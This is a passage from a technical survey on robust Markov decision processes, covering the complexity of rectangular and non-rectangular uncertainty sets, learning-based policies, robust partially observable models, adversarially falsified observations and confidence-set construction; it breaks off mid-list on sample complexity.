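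Uncertainty about rewards is much easier to handle than uncertainty about transitions. If the planner knows the transition probabilities and has a finite list of possible reward functions, a linear program finds the best worst-case policy, even if the list isn't rectangular. The return is linear in the rewards because it is the sum, over all states and actions, of the discounted number of visits times the reward. Transition probabilities change the number of visits, and their effects multiply from one step to the next.

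### The exact cost of rectangular sets

Value iteration approximates the robust value of a rectangular problem to any desired accuracy. *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* (Pérez, 2026) studies the exact version, called the threshold problem, which is to decide whether some policy has a robust value of at least a given number κ. The uncertainty sets are polytopes, meaning bounded sets defined by finitely many linear inequalities, such as upper and lower limits on each probability.

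Take an sa-rectangular set and a deterministic policy π. The worst-case values of π are the largest numbers v(s) that satisfy

v(s) ≤ r(s, π(s)) + γ Σₛ′ p(s′) · v(s′) for every p in U(s, π(s)).

This gives infinitely many inequalities for each state, one for every distribution p. Linear programming duality replaces them with finitely many by adding one unknown for each inequality that defines the polytope. The result is an ordinary linear program with at most (m + 1) · S unknowns, where S is the number of states and m is the largest number of inequalities that define any one polytope. Policy evaluation is therefore in P, the class of problems solvable in polynomial time.

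The threshold problem for these sets is in NP, because some deterministic stationary policy is optimal and one can check any proposed policy by evaluating it. For a fixed discount factor, robust policy iteration solves the problem in polynomial time. Pérez bounds the number of rounds by T · S · (A − 1), where A is the number of actions and T is roughly S / (1 − γ) · log( S² / (1 − γ) ). For the machine that can break, the bound is 148, although two evaluations were enough. The bound grows without limit as γ approaches 1. By contrast, a linear program solves ordinary MDPs in polynomial time whatever the discount factor.

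With s-rectangular polytopes, the best policy may have to randomise with irrational probabilities, so one cannot simply write down a candidate and check it. Pérez translates the threshold problem into a logical statement about real numbers, namely that there are action probabilities and state values for which certain inequalities hold for all kernels in the set. Known algorithms can decide such statements with polynomial memory, which puts the problem in PSPACE, but they may need exponential time. Membership in PSPACE is only an upper limit on the difficulty of finding exact answers, and the algorithms of Ho and colleagues still approximate the robust value quickly.

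Hardness can also depend on how the uncertainty set is described. Earlier work had covered polytopes given as a list of their corners, but most people specify them by inequalities. A box in 50 dimensions can be described by 100 inequalities but has about 10¹⁵ corners, so the earlier result had little bearing on sets given by inequalities.

Pérez proves that the threshold problem is at least as hard as deciding who wins a parity game. In a parity game, two players move a token around a finite graph forever. Each node has a number, and the winner depends on whether the highest number that recurs infinitely often is even or odd. An earlier reduction turns these games into games about a discounted sum of payoffs, which are easy to express as robust MDPs. The planner picks an action, and nature picks any distribution over the possible next nodes, so nature can make any move that an opponent moving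 the token could make.

The best established algorithms for parity games take quasi-polynomial time, slightly more than polynomial, and whether a polynomial-time algorithm exists has been an open question for decades. A November 2025 preprint presents one, but Pérez still described the question as open in 2026. Even if that algorithm is correct, it would not show that robust MDPs can be solved in polynomial time, because the reduction turns parity games into robust MDPs and not the reverse. It would only remove one reason to expect robust MDPs to be hard.

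Pérez also reduces the computation of bisimulation metrics to the threshold problem. These metrics measure how differently two states of an MDP behave. The reduction builds a robust MDP whose states are pairs of original states and whose reward is proportional to the difference between their rewards. Nature chooses how to match up the two states' random next states to minimize future differences. The robust value of a pair then equals the distance between its two states.

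### Sets driven by common factors

Since general sets are intractable, researchers have looked for sets that link the states but still allow fast planning. In an r-rectangular set, every transition distribution is a mixture of the same r unknown distributions, called factors:

P(s, a) = u₁(s, a) · w₁ + … + uᵣ(s, a) · wᵣ

The planner knows the mixing weights u, and nature picks each factor wᵢ from its own set. For example, a doctor might believe that patients fall into a few underlying types, each with its own unknown prognosis. Symptoms and treatment determine how likely each type is, and the prognoses are the factors, which stay the same throughout the model.

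Planning with such a set takes little computation if the reward depends only on the current state and action. Grand-Clément adds a state for each factor. The agent first moves to factor i with the known probability uᵢ, and from there to the next ordinary state according to wᵢ. Nature acts only in the factor states, independently in each, so the enlarged model is sa-rectangular. Each round requires solving nature's problem only once per factor. With 1,000 states, 10 actions and 20 factors, that is 20 minimisations per round, compared with 10,000 for a general sa-rectangular set.

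But the link between the states does not raise the guarantee when the reward doesn't depend on the next state. The worst-case values are the same as for the sa-rectangular extension, where nature may choose different factors for every state and action, and Grand-Clément proves that the deterministic stationary policies that are optimal from every starting state are the same too. With such rewards, a next state is good or bad only because of its value v(s′), which is the same wherever the agent comes from. So the same prognosis is the worst for a given type of patient, whatever the symptoms and treatment, and nature would choose it for every state and action even if it were allowed to vary it.

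The equivalence also covers some more general sets, including those with uncertain mixing weights.

The reversible lane shows why the assumption about rewards is necessary. Both trips depend on a single factor, p, but the reward depends on which way the lane runs, so no value of p is worst for both trips.

One could try to restore the assumption by adding the states "across" and "stuck" and paying the reward on leaving "across". Then the probability of getting across is p from one side and 1 − p from the other, and the set is no longer r-rectangular. (If it were, its worst case would equal that of its rectangular extension, which is zero.)

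### The clique reduction

When rewards depend on the next state, even a single common factor can make policy evaluation NP-hard. Grand-Clément proves this using the NP-hard clique problem, which is to decide whether a network of people contains a group of a given size in which everybody knows everybody else.

Each person is a state, and there is one extra starting state. Nature chooses one distribution p over people, and in every period the agent moves to a person drawn from p, regardless of its current state. The reward is 0 if the current and next person know each other, and 1 if they don't or if they are the same person. The move out of the starting state earns 0.

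Nature therefore lowers the return by making successive people likely to know each other. If it spreads p evenly over a clique of k people, the same person comes up twice in a row with probability 1/k, and otherwise the two know each other, so the expected reward per period is 1/k. A theorem of Motzkin and Straus implies that no choice of p gives a lower expected reward than an even spread over the largest clique. With γ = ½, the discount weights of all periods after the first add up to 1, so the worst-case return is 1 divided by the size of the largest clique. An algorithm that evaluated this policy quickly could therefore be used to find that size quickly.

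The rectangular extension of this set is trivial to solve, but the answer is useless. Nature can choose a different distribution for each person, so it always moves to someone the current person knows. The worst-case return is therefore 0 in any network where everyone knows at least one other person, whatever the clique sizes. With a single common factor and rewards of this kind, the best policy may also need to depend on the history.

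Whether rewards depend on the next state matters much less for rectangular sets. If the rewards are fixed and the set is convex and s-rectangular, the planner can replace each reward with its expected value, and the problem remains tractable. But if both rewards and transitions are uncertain, a similar clique argument shows that evaluation is NP-hard even for convex s-rectangular polytopes. According to Grand-Clément, most papers that treat both as uncertain assume that rewards do not depend on the next state.

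### A limit on the number of bad periods

A rectangular set lets nature choose the worst transition probabilities in the set in every period. In "Lightning does not strike twice", Mannor, Mebel and Xu proposed a less pessimistic model in which nature may deviate from the nominal kernel at most K times in a run. Dynamic programming works for this model once the state includes the number of deviations so far.

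In the example of the machine that can break, the risky action keeps the machine working with probability 0.95 in a normal period and 0.90 in a bad one. When every period could be bad, the owner played safe and was guaranteed 6.00. If no bad periods are left, the risky action is worth 6.90. With one, two or three left, the owner still takes the risk, and the guaranteed values are 6.59, 6.33 and 6.13. The owner plays safe only when four or more are left.

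The same researchers later generalised the idea to k-rectangular sets. A set is k-rectangular if, for any group of states the agent has yet to visit, nature's earlier choices leave nature with one of at most k sets of options there. An s-rectangular set has k = 1, because earlier choices never restrict later ones, and a limit of K deviations gives k = K + 1. The planner can compute an exactly optimal policy by dynamic programming on a model with at most k times as many states. However, k can be very large even for sets that look simple, such as a union of several s-rectangular sets.

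A more serious problem is that the planner has to observe the probabilities that nature chose, not just what happened. The owner of a machine that is still running cannot tell whether its chance of surviving the last period was 95 or 90 per cent, so the owner cannot count the bad periods or follow the optimal policy. The general k-rectangular method also assumes that the horizon is finite and that the agent visits each state at most once. Grand-Clément considers it unclear how to extend the method to infinite horizons.

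### Searching the set with gradients

Because no Bellman equation holds, Li and colleagues search the uncertainty set directly. They describe the set with q parameters, which can be far fewer than the transition probabilities if the planner knows something about the structure. They derive a formula for how the policy's return changes with each parameter.

Their first method finds the worst kernel for a fixed policy. Each step changes the parameters in the direction that lowers the policy's return fastest, adds random noise, and, if the result is outside the set, moves it to the nearest point inside. The return can have many local minima, and without the noise the search could get stuck in one. For any convex, compact set of parameters, the expected result is within ε of the true worst case after enough steps. The number of steps needed is at most proportional to exp(c · q^b) / ε^a, where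 q is the number of parameters, b > 1 and a > 4. This bound grows exponentially with q, and halving ε multiplies it by more than 16.

The second method leaves out the noise. It repeatedly finds the kernel that looks worst according to the current gradient and moves part of the way towards it. The number of steps grows only as 1/ε², but the error may not go to zero as ε does. Li and colleagues bound the error by δ₁ · (2ε + δ₂). Here δ₂ measures how much more damage, judged by the gradient, nature could do if it could choose from the whole rectangular extension. It is zero for s-rectangular sets, so the error there goes to zero with ε. The factor δ₁ measures how much the kernel can affect how often the agent visits each state, and it can be large. The bound also requires that the agent can get from every state to every other under all kernels in the extension, which excludes problems such as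 a machine that stays broken once it fails.

To find a good policy, Li and colleagues alternate between evaluating the current policy and improving it. They prove that this method comes within ε of the optimum after a number of iterations proportional to 1/ε⁴, and they describe it as the first complete method for non-rectangular sets with a global guarantee. That number counts only policy updates, and each update needs a worst-case evaluation that takes exponential time for a general set.

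The global optimum here is the best *stationary* policy. For a non-rectangular set, a policy with memory may guarantee a higher return, so "global" has a narrower meaning here than in the theorems for rectangular sets.

### Balls around the whole kernel

Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular L_p Robust Markov Decision Processes*, restrict the shape of the set instead. Their uncertainty set is a single Lp ball around the nominal kernel P̂, with one radius β for all the transition probabilities together. With p = 2, the distance is Euclidean. Nature can concentrate the whole deviation β in a few states or spread it over many, but it can't deviate by β in every state at once.

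They observe that one can think of nature's choice as having two stages. Nature first divides the budget among the state-action pairs, giving each pair its own radius b(s, a). After that, the problem is sa-rectangular, and it is known that the worst kernel shifts probability between next states in one common direction k, by an amount proportional to b(s, a). The ball is the union of these infinitely many rectangular sets. Combining the two stages gives the worst-case return of a policy as

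nominal return − γ · max over b and k of (k · v) (d · b) / (1 + γ k · v_b).

Here v is the policy's value function under the nominal kernel, d counts the policy's discounted visits to each state-action pair, and v_b is the discounted total of b from each state onward. The first bracket is the value the policy loses per unit of budget, and the second is how often the agent visits the places where nature has used the budget. The denominator accounts for how the shifts also change where the agent goes later.

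The formula is exact and needs only quantities computed from the nominal kernel, but it contains a maximum over products of b and k, which is not a routine optimisation problem. Kumar and colleagues argue that the known hardness proof does not apply to their sets. That proof translates an integer program with many constraints into a polytope with equally many faces, whereas a ball has one constraint. This is a good reason to look for a fast algorithm, but it does not prove that one exists. They call the problem only "potentially tractable". In their experiments, evaluation methods based on the formula did much better than brute-force search.

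They also assume that β is small enough for every point in the ball to be a valid kernel. This is quite restrictive. No nominal probability can be zero, or the ball would contain negative probabilities. With 1,000 possible next states, the smallest nominal probability is at most 0.001, so for p = 2 the radius can hardly be larger than 0.001.

### Is it worth leaving rectangular sets?

The case for non-rectangular sets is mainly statistical. Li and colleagues point out that, with plenty of data, the smallest confidence sets for the true kernel are ellipsoids around the estimate, which are not rectangular. This holds even if the estimation errors in different states are independent, because a rectangular set includes the very unlikely case where all the errors are large and harmful at once.

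Kumar and colleagues make the same point with volumes. A ball in ten dimensions fills only 0.25 per cent of the cube around it, and the share shrinks exponentially with dimension. But volumes exaggerate the difference, because the worst case depends on how far the set extends in harmful directions. Suppose a planner has 100 independent estimates with equal standard errors, and the return falls by 1 for each standard error by which any of them is too optimistic. A box that contains all the true values with 95 per cent confidence has to allow about 3.5 standard errors for each, so the worst loss is about 347. A ball with the same confidence has a radius of 11.2 standard errors, but its worst case spreads the error across all 100 estimates, at 1.12 standard errors each, for a loss of about 112. The box therefore overstates the loss by a factor of about three, far less than the ratio of the volumes.

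Non-rectangular sets can appear even when the model is exactly right. A cautious planner may want to maximise the average return over the worst 5 per cent of runs. Grand-Clément shows that, for a given policy, this average equals the worst-case expected return when nature may multiply the probability of any complete run by up to 20. This limit applies to the whole run rather than to each step separately, so the set is not rectangular. The rectangular version allows a factor of up to 20 at every step, which could compound to about ten trillion over ten steps.

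Grand-Clément argues that the non-rectangular uncertainty sets that dynamic programming can handle without extra states are equivalent to rectangular ones for evaluating policies, so it may be easier to use rectangular sets directly. Factor models are the main example of these non-rectangular sets.

These two positions are compatible. Less conservative sets exist, but to benefit from them the planner must give up ordinary dynamic programming and then do a long search, accept an error bound, or observe more than most planners can. Whether that is worthwhile probably depends more on the number of unknown parameters than on the number of states. The guarantee of Li and colleagues is exponential in q, so it helps little when each of 10,000 state-action pairs has its own unknown distribution. But if two or three unknown quantities determine the whole kernel, as p does for the lane, the planner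 can evaluate a policy on a fine grid of their values and closely approximate its true worst case.

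## Theorems on learning, hidden states and false observations

When only a few unknown quantities determine the kernel, an agent may be able to learn them from experience. A stationary policy cannot use what the agent learns, because it chooses actions based only on the current state. If the uncertainty set is convex and s-rectangular, some stationary policy is still optimal. With other sets, a policy that uses memory can perform much better, provided that the environment stays the same while the agent learns about it.

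### What one trip can teach

If the driver knows only that p is either 0 or 1, learning from the first trip raises the guarantee from 2.37 to 4.29. Grand-Clément gives the general formulas for both guarantees. Each trip takes two periods and brings its reward in the second, so a driver who knew p would earn γ + γ³ + γ⁵ + …, which is γ / (1 − γ²), or 4.74. A stationary driver who goes north with probability x earns a share x of this if p = 1 and a share 1 − x if p = 0. The smaller share is at most ½, so the best guarantee for a stationary driver is 2.37.

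The learner's first trip succeeds half the time, whatever p is, and every later trip succeeds:

γ · [ ½ + γ² / (1 − γ²) ] = 0.9 × (0.5 + 4.26) ≈ 4.29.

No policy can guarantee more, because under one of the two kernels the first trip fails at least half the time, and the later trips cannot be improved. The learner therefore loses 0.45, half the value of one trip, by not knowing p. The stationary driver loses half the value of every trip.

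The driver can get most of this benefit with a finite memory. Grand-Clément shows that, for any ε above zero, some policy comes within ε of the best guarantee and becomes stationary after a fixed number of periods. With γ = 0.9, rewards of at most 1 and ε = 0.1, 44 periods are enough.

Now suppose the roads can swap between trips. Each time the driver returns to the depot, nature sets p to 0 or 1 again, based on what has happened so far. If the driver is more likely to go north, nature jams the north road, so no trip has more than a ½ chance of success. The best guarantee is again 2.37, which the driver can achieve by tossing a coin every time. The driver who commits to a road after the first trip earns only 0.45 in total if nature swaps the roads once. So a policy that learns quickly in a fixed environment can guarantee much less in a changing one than a policy that never learns.

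### Three models of a changing environment

The damage a changing environment can do depends on what information nature can use when it chooses the transition kernel. Grand-Clément distinguishes three cases. In all of them, nature chooses a kernel from U in each period, and its choice can depend on the agent's policy and the history up to the previous period. The choice can also depend on the current state and action in the first case, on the current state but not the action in the second, and on neither in the third. The table compares the guarantees for the driver with two candidate kernels and for the reversible lane.

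| What nature sees before it moves | Equivalent fixed uncertainty set | Driver | Lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| State and action | sa-rectangular extension | 0 | 0 |
| State only | s-rectangular extension | 2.37 | 0 |
| Neither | None in general | 2.37 | ½ |
| Nothing (one kernel, chosen at the start) | U itself | 4.29 | ½ |

The driver gets nothing in the first row because nature waits until the car has turned north and then jams the north road.

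Links between states, such as the rule "if the lane is open inbound, it must be closed outbound", disappear in the first two cases because the agent is in only one state at a time, and nature can switch to a different kernel in U before the agent reaches another. The only remaining restriction is that the transitions in the current state must occur in some member of U, which is how the s-rectangular extension is defined. If nature also sees the action, the same reasoning applies to each state-action pair and gives the sa-rectangular extension.

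Although nature can change the kernel over time, its most harmful reply to a stationary policy is then a single kernel, as with any rectangular set. Here that kernel belongs to the extension. The agent can't gain from learning, because nature has the same options after every history as it had at the start and can always limit the agent to the robust value of the current state. Grand-Clément proves that a stationary policy is optimal in both cases for every compact set, convex or not. He points out that the problem with a changing environment has nicer properties than the original one with a fixed kernel.

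The rectangular bound of 0 for the lane is more than an artefact of dynamic programming, because it is the exact value when the lane's operator watches the traffic and closes whichever direction the next car needs. A rectangular set protects a planner against an environment that reacts at every step. This is probably needlessly cautious against the weather, but it may not be against a competitor or an attacker.

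In the remaining, harder case, nature must choose a whole kernel before it sees the agent's state. It knows only the probabilities of the agent's possible states, so its own problem is partially observable. The links between states now matter, but a changing nature can still do much more harm than a fixed one. One of Grand-Clément's examples has two states and an agent that makes no decisions and earns 1 whenever it stays in the same state. Each period, nature sets the probability λ that the next state is the first one, regardless of the current state. By alternating between λ = 0 and λ = 1, nature moves the agent every time and keeps the return at 0. If λ must stay fixed, the lowest return with γ = 0.9 is 4.99.

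Stationary policies may also be suboptimal here. In another of his examples, the best policy randomises differently in the first period than in later ones and guarantees 0.3125, compared with 0.3 for the best stationary policy.

### Long-run averages and learning algorithms

With a discount factor, early rewards count most, so learning always loses some reward. Some theorists instead study the long-run average reward per period, which no finite run of mistakes can change. A driver who knows p averages ½, because every trip takes two periods. When p may be 0 or 1, the learner also guarantees ½, while the best stationary policy guarantees only ¼.

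Wang and Si (2025), in *Bellman Optimality of Average-Reward Robust Markov Decision Processes with a Constant Gain*, analyse s-rectangular sets. Their robust Bellman equation has an extra unknown, α*, which is the reward per period. If the equation has a solution, α* is the best average the agent can guarantee when nature may change the kernel over time, and a stationary policy achieves it. The agent can sometimes guarantee more when the kernel is fixed. Let α′ be the corresponding value when nature has to move first in each state. If the sets are compact and neither side can stop the other from reaching any state, a stationary policy is optimal against a fixed kernel exactly when α′ = α*. For the driver, α* is ¼ and α′ is ½, so an optimal policy against a fixed kernel needs memory.

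In a second paper, the same researchers drop rectangularity altogether. Wang and Si (2026), in *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs*, let U be almost any set of kernels, but nature has to pick one and keep it. They measure a learning policy by its regret. If α(P) is the best average reward attainable under kernel P, the regret after T periods is

T · α(P) − (expected total reward in the first T periods).

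Regret is sublinear if the regret per period goes to zero as the number of periods T grows. Wang and Si prove that any policy with sublinear regret under every kernel in U is robustly optimal.

The proof is short. Under each kernel P, such a policy averages α(P) in the long run, so its worst case is the smallest α(P) in the set. No policy can average more than α(P) under P, so none has a better worst case. It follows that

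max over π of min over P in U of average(π, P) = min over P in U of α(P),

whatever the shape of U. The learner never has to search for a worst kernel, which is the step that makes general sets so hard to handle in the discounted problem. It also does more than the robust objective requires. In the long run, it earns as much under every kernel in U as a planner who knew that kernel from the start, so there is no conservatism left.

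Such policies exist if every kernel in U is weakly communicating. In a weakly communicating environment, the agent can get from any state to any other under some policy, except for states that it eventually leaves for good under every policy. For such environments, an algorithm by Zhang and Xie has regret roughly proportional to √T with high probability. Wang and Si turn it into a policy for an unlimited horizon by running it in blocks, each twice as long as the one before, and discarding all data at the start of each block.

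Without a condition like this, the result can fail completely. Wang and Si describe an agent that makes a single choice between two actions at the start and can never revisit it. Under one candidate kernel, the first action leads to a reward of 1 in every later period and the second to a reward of 0. Under the other kernel, the rewards are swapped. Every policy therefore loses at least half of the attainable average under at least one of the kernels. The machine that stays broken once it fails also violates the condition, as does any environment in which the agent can make an irreversible mistake. This is a serious restriction for an LLM agent that can delete files or send payments.

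### What learning costs at the start

A policy that is optimal for the long-run average reward can perform very badly for any finite length of time, because rewards in a finite period don't affect that average. Wang and Si prove this with an environment in which there is nothing to learn. It has one state and two actions, one with reward 1 and the other with reward 0. A policy can take the zero-reward action infinitely many times, but in a share of periods that shrinks to zero. Its average reward still approaches 1, although its total loss grows without limit. The loss can grow at any rate slower than linear in time.

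Real learning algorithms do better than that, but they keep exploring, so their losses keep growing too. If regret is proportional to √T, the total loss after a million periods is about a thousand times a constant that depends on the environment.

Wang and Si also construct a policy that avoids this growth. It starts by following the stationary policy that is optimal for P*, the kernel with the lowest α(P). Meanwhile, it tests whether the observed transitions are consistent with P*. The test statistic is the average probability of those transitions under many alternative kernels, divided by their probability under P*. If this ratio reaches 1/ρ, the policy switches to a learning algorithm for the rest of the current block.

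If P* is correct, the probability of a false alarm is at most ρ, no matter how long the test runs. If the transitions differ from those under P*, the expected time until the alarm grows only with log(1/ρ), so false alarms can be made very rare without much delay. Suppose the north road is clear 60 per cent of the time under P* but 80 per cent of the time in reality. A test designed for this alternative would need about 50 trips on average for ρ = 1 per cent and about 100 for ρ = 0.01 per cent.

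If the environment is the worst one, the policy's total shortfall relative to the robust average never exceeds a constant of the same order as the difference in value between the best and worst starting states. If the true kernel allows a higher average, either the stationary policy already does well enough or the test triggers a switch to the learner.

This is the most practical of the learning results, but the planner needs to know P* in advance. For a large set of kernels without helpful structure, finding P* could be as difficult as the searches that the learning theorem avoided. All these guarantees also require the kernel to stay fixed. If the environment can change at every step, then by the earlier argument past observations don't help in the worst case.

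### When the agent cannot see the state

So far the agent has always known which state it is in. In a partially observable MDP, memory is useful even when the kernel is known, because several states can produce the same observation and earlier observations help the agent tell them apart. A robust partially observable MDP adds an uncertainty set for the transitions.

Two papers show that these problems are equivalent to games between two players with limited information. *Solving Robust POMDPs with ω-regular Objectives via Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (Latha, Reji and colleagues, 2026) treats logical goals such as reaching a target or avoiding a danger. *Reward Objectives for Robust (PO)MDPs* (Latha, Žikelić and colleagues, 2026) treats rewards. Both assume sa-rectangular sets in which each U(s, a) is a polytope given as a list of corners, and both let nature choose again at every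 step after it learns the action.

The translation splits every step into two moves. The agent chooses an action a in state s, and the game goes to an intermediate position (s, a), where nature chooses a corner of the polytope U(s, a). By choosing corners at random, nature can produce any distribution in the polytope. The game then draws the next state from that distribution, and the agent receives its observation. The papers also translate every game of this type back into a robust partially observable MDP, so neither problem is easier than the other in general. For rewards, the translation preserves the distribution of returns up to a constant factor, so it also works for a planner who cares about the worst few per cent of runs instead of the average.

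Because of the equivalence, known results about games carry over. The table shows how some typical questions change when the agent can no longer observe the state.

| Can the agent guarantee … | Agent sees the state | Agent sees only observations |
|---|---|---|
| that it never enters a bad state? | Linear time | Exponential time in the worst case |
| reaching a target with at least a given probability? | In NP and coNP | Undecidable |
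| an expected discounted reward above a given number? | In NP and coNP | Undecidable |
| a long-run average reward above a given number? | In NP and coNP | Undecidable |

A question is in both NP and coNP if the correct answer, yes or no, always has a proof that a computer can check quickly. No polynomial-time algorithm is known for the three questions marked this way. A question is undecidable if no algorithm, however slow, answers it correctly in every case.

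Some of this undecidability arises even without uncertain transitions. An ordinary partially observable MDP is the special case in which the set contains a single kernel, and computer scientists have long known that the question about reaching a target is undecidable there too. For discounted rewards, an algorithm can still approximate the robust value to any desired precision, and fails only when it has to decide whether the value lies just above a threshold or exactly on it. With a fixed number of steps, the questions about total reward are decidable, though at least as hard as any problem that a computer can solve with polynomial memory. A planner with a discount factor can therefore obtain a floor close to the best possible one, though the computation may be impractically long.

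The difference between a fixed and a changing nature also applies to sensors. *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations* (2026) gives an example in which an agent measures the texture of sand to find out whether a corridor is passable. Its policy may take this measurement at two points. If the sand is angular, a false reading of "smooth" leads to a value of 0 at the first point and 1 at the second. If nature can set the error rate separately at each point, it makes false readings common at the first and rare at the second. If it must use the same rate at both, raising the rate does harm at the first point but brings a benefit at the second, as with the two directions of the lane.

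### When an adversary alters the observation

An adversary can also falsify what an agent observes. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) introduced the state-adversarial MDP for this case. The transition kernel is known and fixed, but for each true state s, the adversary may instead show the agent any state in a set B(s). The agent acts on the state it is shown, while the reward and next state depend on the true state.

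Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, warn against confusing robustness to false state observations with robustness to uncertain transitions. A policy can have an excellent guarantee for every transition kernel in a large uncertainty set and still fail when it receives a false state, because the guarantee assumes that the policy receives the true state.

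For a fixed stationary policy π, the worst-case values satisfy an equation that looks familiar:

V(s) = min over o in B(s) of Σₐ π(o, a) Σₛ′ P(s, a, s′) · [ r(s, a, s′) + γ · V(s′) ].

The adversary shows whichever state o leads the agent to the most harmful action. The right-hand side is a contraction, so evaluating a policy is as easy as it is for a rectangular set. Improving the policy is harder because one observation can stand for several true states, and the agent has to respond to it in the same way in all of them. These links between states restrict the planner, whereas those in non-rectangular robust MDPs restrict nature.

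In a one-step example, a machine is either sound or worn, and the adversary can make a sensor report either condition as the other. Running a sound machine or servicing a worn one earns 1, and the other two combinations earn 0. Always running the machine guarantees 1 if it is certain to be sound, and always servicing it guarantees 1 if it is certain to be worn, but no single policy does both. If the two conditions are equally likely, the best guaranteed expected reward is ½, which the owner can get by ignoring the sensor and tossing a coin.

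Zhang and colleagues proved that some problems of this kind have no memoryless policy that is optimal from every starting state, but left open whether memory would help. Kaplowitz, Bohnet Zurcher and colleagues (2026), in *Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs*, prove that it does not always help. By contrast, Grand-Clément shows that when only the transitions are uncertain, some policy is always optimal from every known starting state, because the agent can see where it starts and choose its plan accordingly. An agent with falsified observations can't do that, so its guarantee holds for a particular starting distribution, and its policy may not be optimal if the planner gets that distribution wrong.

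For a given starting distribution, an optimal policy does exist, and Kaplowitz and colleagues give a method for approximating it. They split each step into two half-steps. The adversary chooses the observation in the first, and the agent acts in the second. Using √γ as the discount factor for each half-step leaves the total return unchanged. This gives a game in which only one player sees the state. An existing search algorithm computes upper and lower bounds on the game's value and stops once they are close enough.

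Memory can help the agent, but the adversary may have memory too. In a small game that Kaplowitz and colleagues also solved by hand, the agent's value is 0.25 if neither side has memory and 0 if both do. In their test on a 12-decision version of the Atari game Freeway, the value was 0.857 without an adversary, 0.817 when both sides had memory and 0.759 when neither did. These comparisons change both sides' memory at once, whereas giving more memory to the agent alone could never lower its guarantee.

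From the standard starting position in Freeway, the agent could play a fixed sequence of moves without looking at the screen, so false observations did no harm. The test therefore used a modified game that started the agent at random in one of two positions that the adversary could make look alike. This game took about two seconds to solve, but only because many of its positions were equivalent. On randomly generated games, every two additional steps multiplied the computing time by 20 to 30.

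Another response is to restrict the adversary. *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error* (2025) allows it to show only states that have the same optimal action as the true one. The ordinary optimal policy then takes the right action whichever state it is shown, so it is robust without losing any ordinary return. The paper argues that small perturbations rarely change the optimal action in practice, so the restricted problem hardly differs from the original in complex environments. *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (2025) adopts the same restriction but studies the conflict between ordinary and robust returns that still arises when a policy is trained.

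The restriction seems reasonable for a camera image with a little added noise, but by definition it excludes the machine example and every attack that aims to change what the agent ought to do. Someone who can rewrite a web page that an LLM agent reads has no reason to follow the restriction.

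## Statistical theory of building the set and of truths outside it

The robust guarantee holds only if the true kernel is in the uncertainty set. With enough independent samples from an unchanging environment, a planner can build a set that contains the true kernel with any chosen probability below 1. The number of samples needed depends mainly on the number of possible next states. The distance used to define the set determines whether it can include events that nobody has observed. If the true kernel lies outside the set, the policy's return may fall below the guaranteed minimum, and the possible shortfall grows quickly with the planning horizon.

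### Building a confidence set from counts

Suppose the planner has tried one action in one state n times and recorded which of S possible next states followed. Let p be the true distribution over next states and p̂ the observed frequencies. The L1 distance between them is twice the total variation distance. Four steps give a radius r such that the L1 distance exceeds r with probability at most δ.

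1. The L1 distance equals twice the largest gap p̂(E) − p(E) over all events E, where an event is any group of next states.
2. For a single event, Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability of a gap of r/2 or more to exp(−n·r²/2).
3. There are 2^S − 2 events to check, leaving out the empty group and the full one, whose gaps are always zero. The probability that any of them has a gap of r/2 or more is at most (2^S − 2) · exp(−n·r²/2).
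4. Setting this equal to δ and solving for r gives

r = √( (2/n) · ln( (2^S − 2) / δ ) ).

With 10 next states, 1,000 samples and 95 per cent confidence, r is about 0.14, or 0.07 in total variation. For the driver who found the north road clear on 600 of 1,000 trips, the formula gives a range for p of 0.557 to 0.643. The usual statistical interval, 0.57 to 0.63, is a little narrower because it uses a large-sample approximation.

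To cover the whole kernel, the planner builds one such ball for each of the S·A state-action pairs and replaces δ with δ/(S·A), so that the error probabilities add up to at most δ. The resulting set is sa-rectangular. With 10 states and 2 actions, the radius rises only from 0.14 to 0.16.

The number of next states matters much more, because it appears as an exponent inside the logarithm. With a million next states, a radius of 0.14 takes about 70 million samples per state-action pair, or 700 trillion samples in total if there are 10 actions. A planner who knows that only ten states can follow any given action can use S = 10 in the formula and avoid collecting most of these samples. An LLM agent whose state is its whole text history gets at most one sample per state in a run. With n = 1, the 95 per cent radius is larger than 2, the greatest possible L1 distance, so the set contains every possible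 distribution over next states.

### The percentile guarantee

Let U be a set built this way, and let ẑ be the robust value of the best policy for it. If U contains the true kernel P*, which happens with probability at least 1 − δ, that policy earns at least ẑ in expectation. So if many planners each collected their own data and followed this procedure, at most a share δ of them would get a policy whose expected return is below the ẑ they computed.

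The guarantee holds even though the planner chose the policy after seeing the data. When P* is in U, the worst case over U is a lower bound on the true value of every policy at once, including one whose estimated value is high only by luck. This removes the optimizer's curse from the guaranteed value but makes the planner more cautious.

In a Bayesian version, the planner has a probability distribution over kernels. If U has a probability of 95 per cent, the kernels under which the policy earns less than ẑ have a total probability of at most 5 per cent, so ẑ is a lower bound on the 5th percentile of the policy's return.

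The true percentile can be much higher than this bound, because a policy can still perform well under a kernel outside U. In the earlier example of 100 independent estimates, the worst loss was 347 over a 95 per cent box and 112 over a 95 per cent ball. If errors in opposite directions cancel, the total error for a policy fixed in advance has a standard deviation of 10, and the loss exceeds 16 only 5 per cent of the time. Part of the difference is needed to allow for choosing the policy after seeing the data, and the rest is probably unnecessary caution.

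### How many samples a robust policy needs

More data shrink a confidence set but do not remove a real difference between the environment the data come from and the one where the policy will run. Yang, Zhang and Zhang (2022), in *Towards Theoretical Understandings of Robust Markov Decision Processes*, give the example of a treatment plan for one hospital based on records from another. The planner chooses a fixed radius ρ to cover the difference between the two hospitals, and uses samples only to estimate the nominal model at the centre of the uncertainty set.

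Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, ask how many samples it takes to find a policy whose robust value is within ε of the best. They assume sa-rectangular sets, rewards between 0 and 1, and a simulator that can produce a transition from any state and action on request. The algorithm estimates the nominal kernel by counting and then runs robust value iteration. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the number of samples per state-action pair is

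- 1 / ((1 − γ)³ ε²) for an ordinary MDP;
- 1 / ((1 − γ)² · max(1 − γ, ρ) · ε²) for a total-variation ball;
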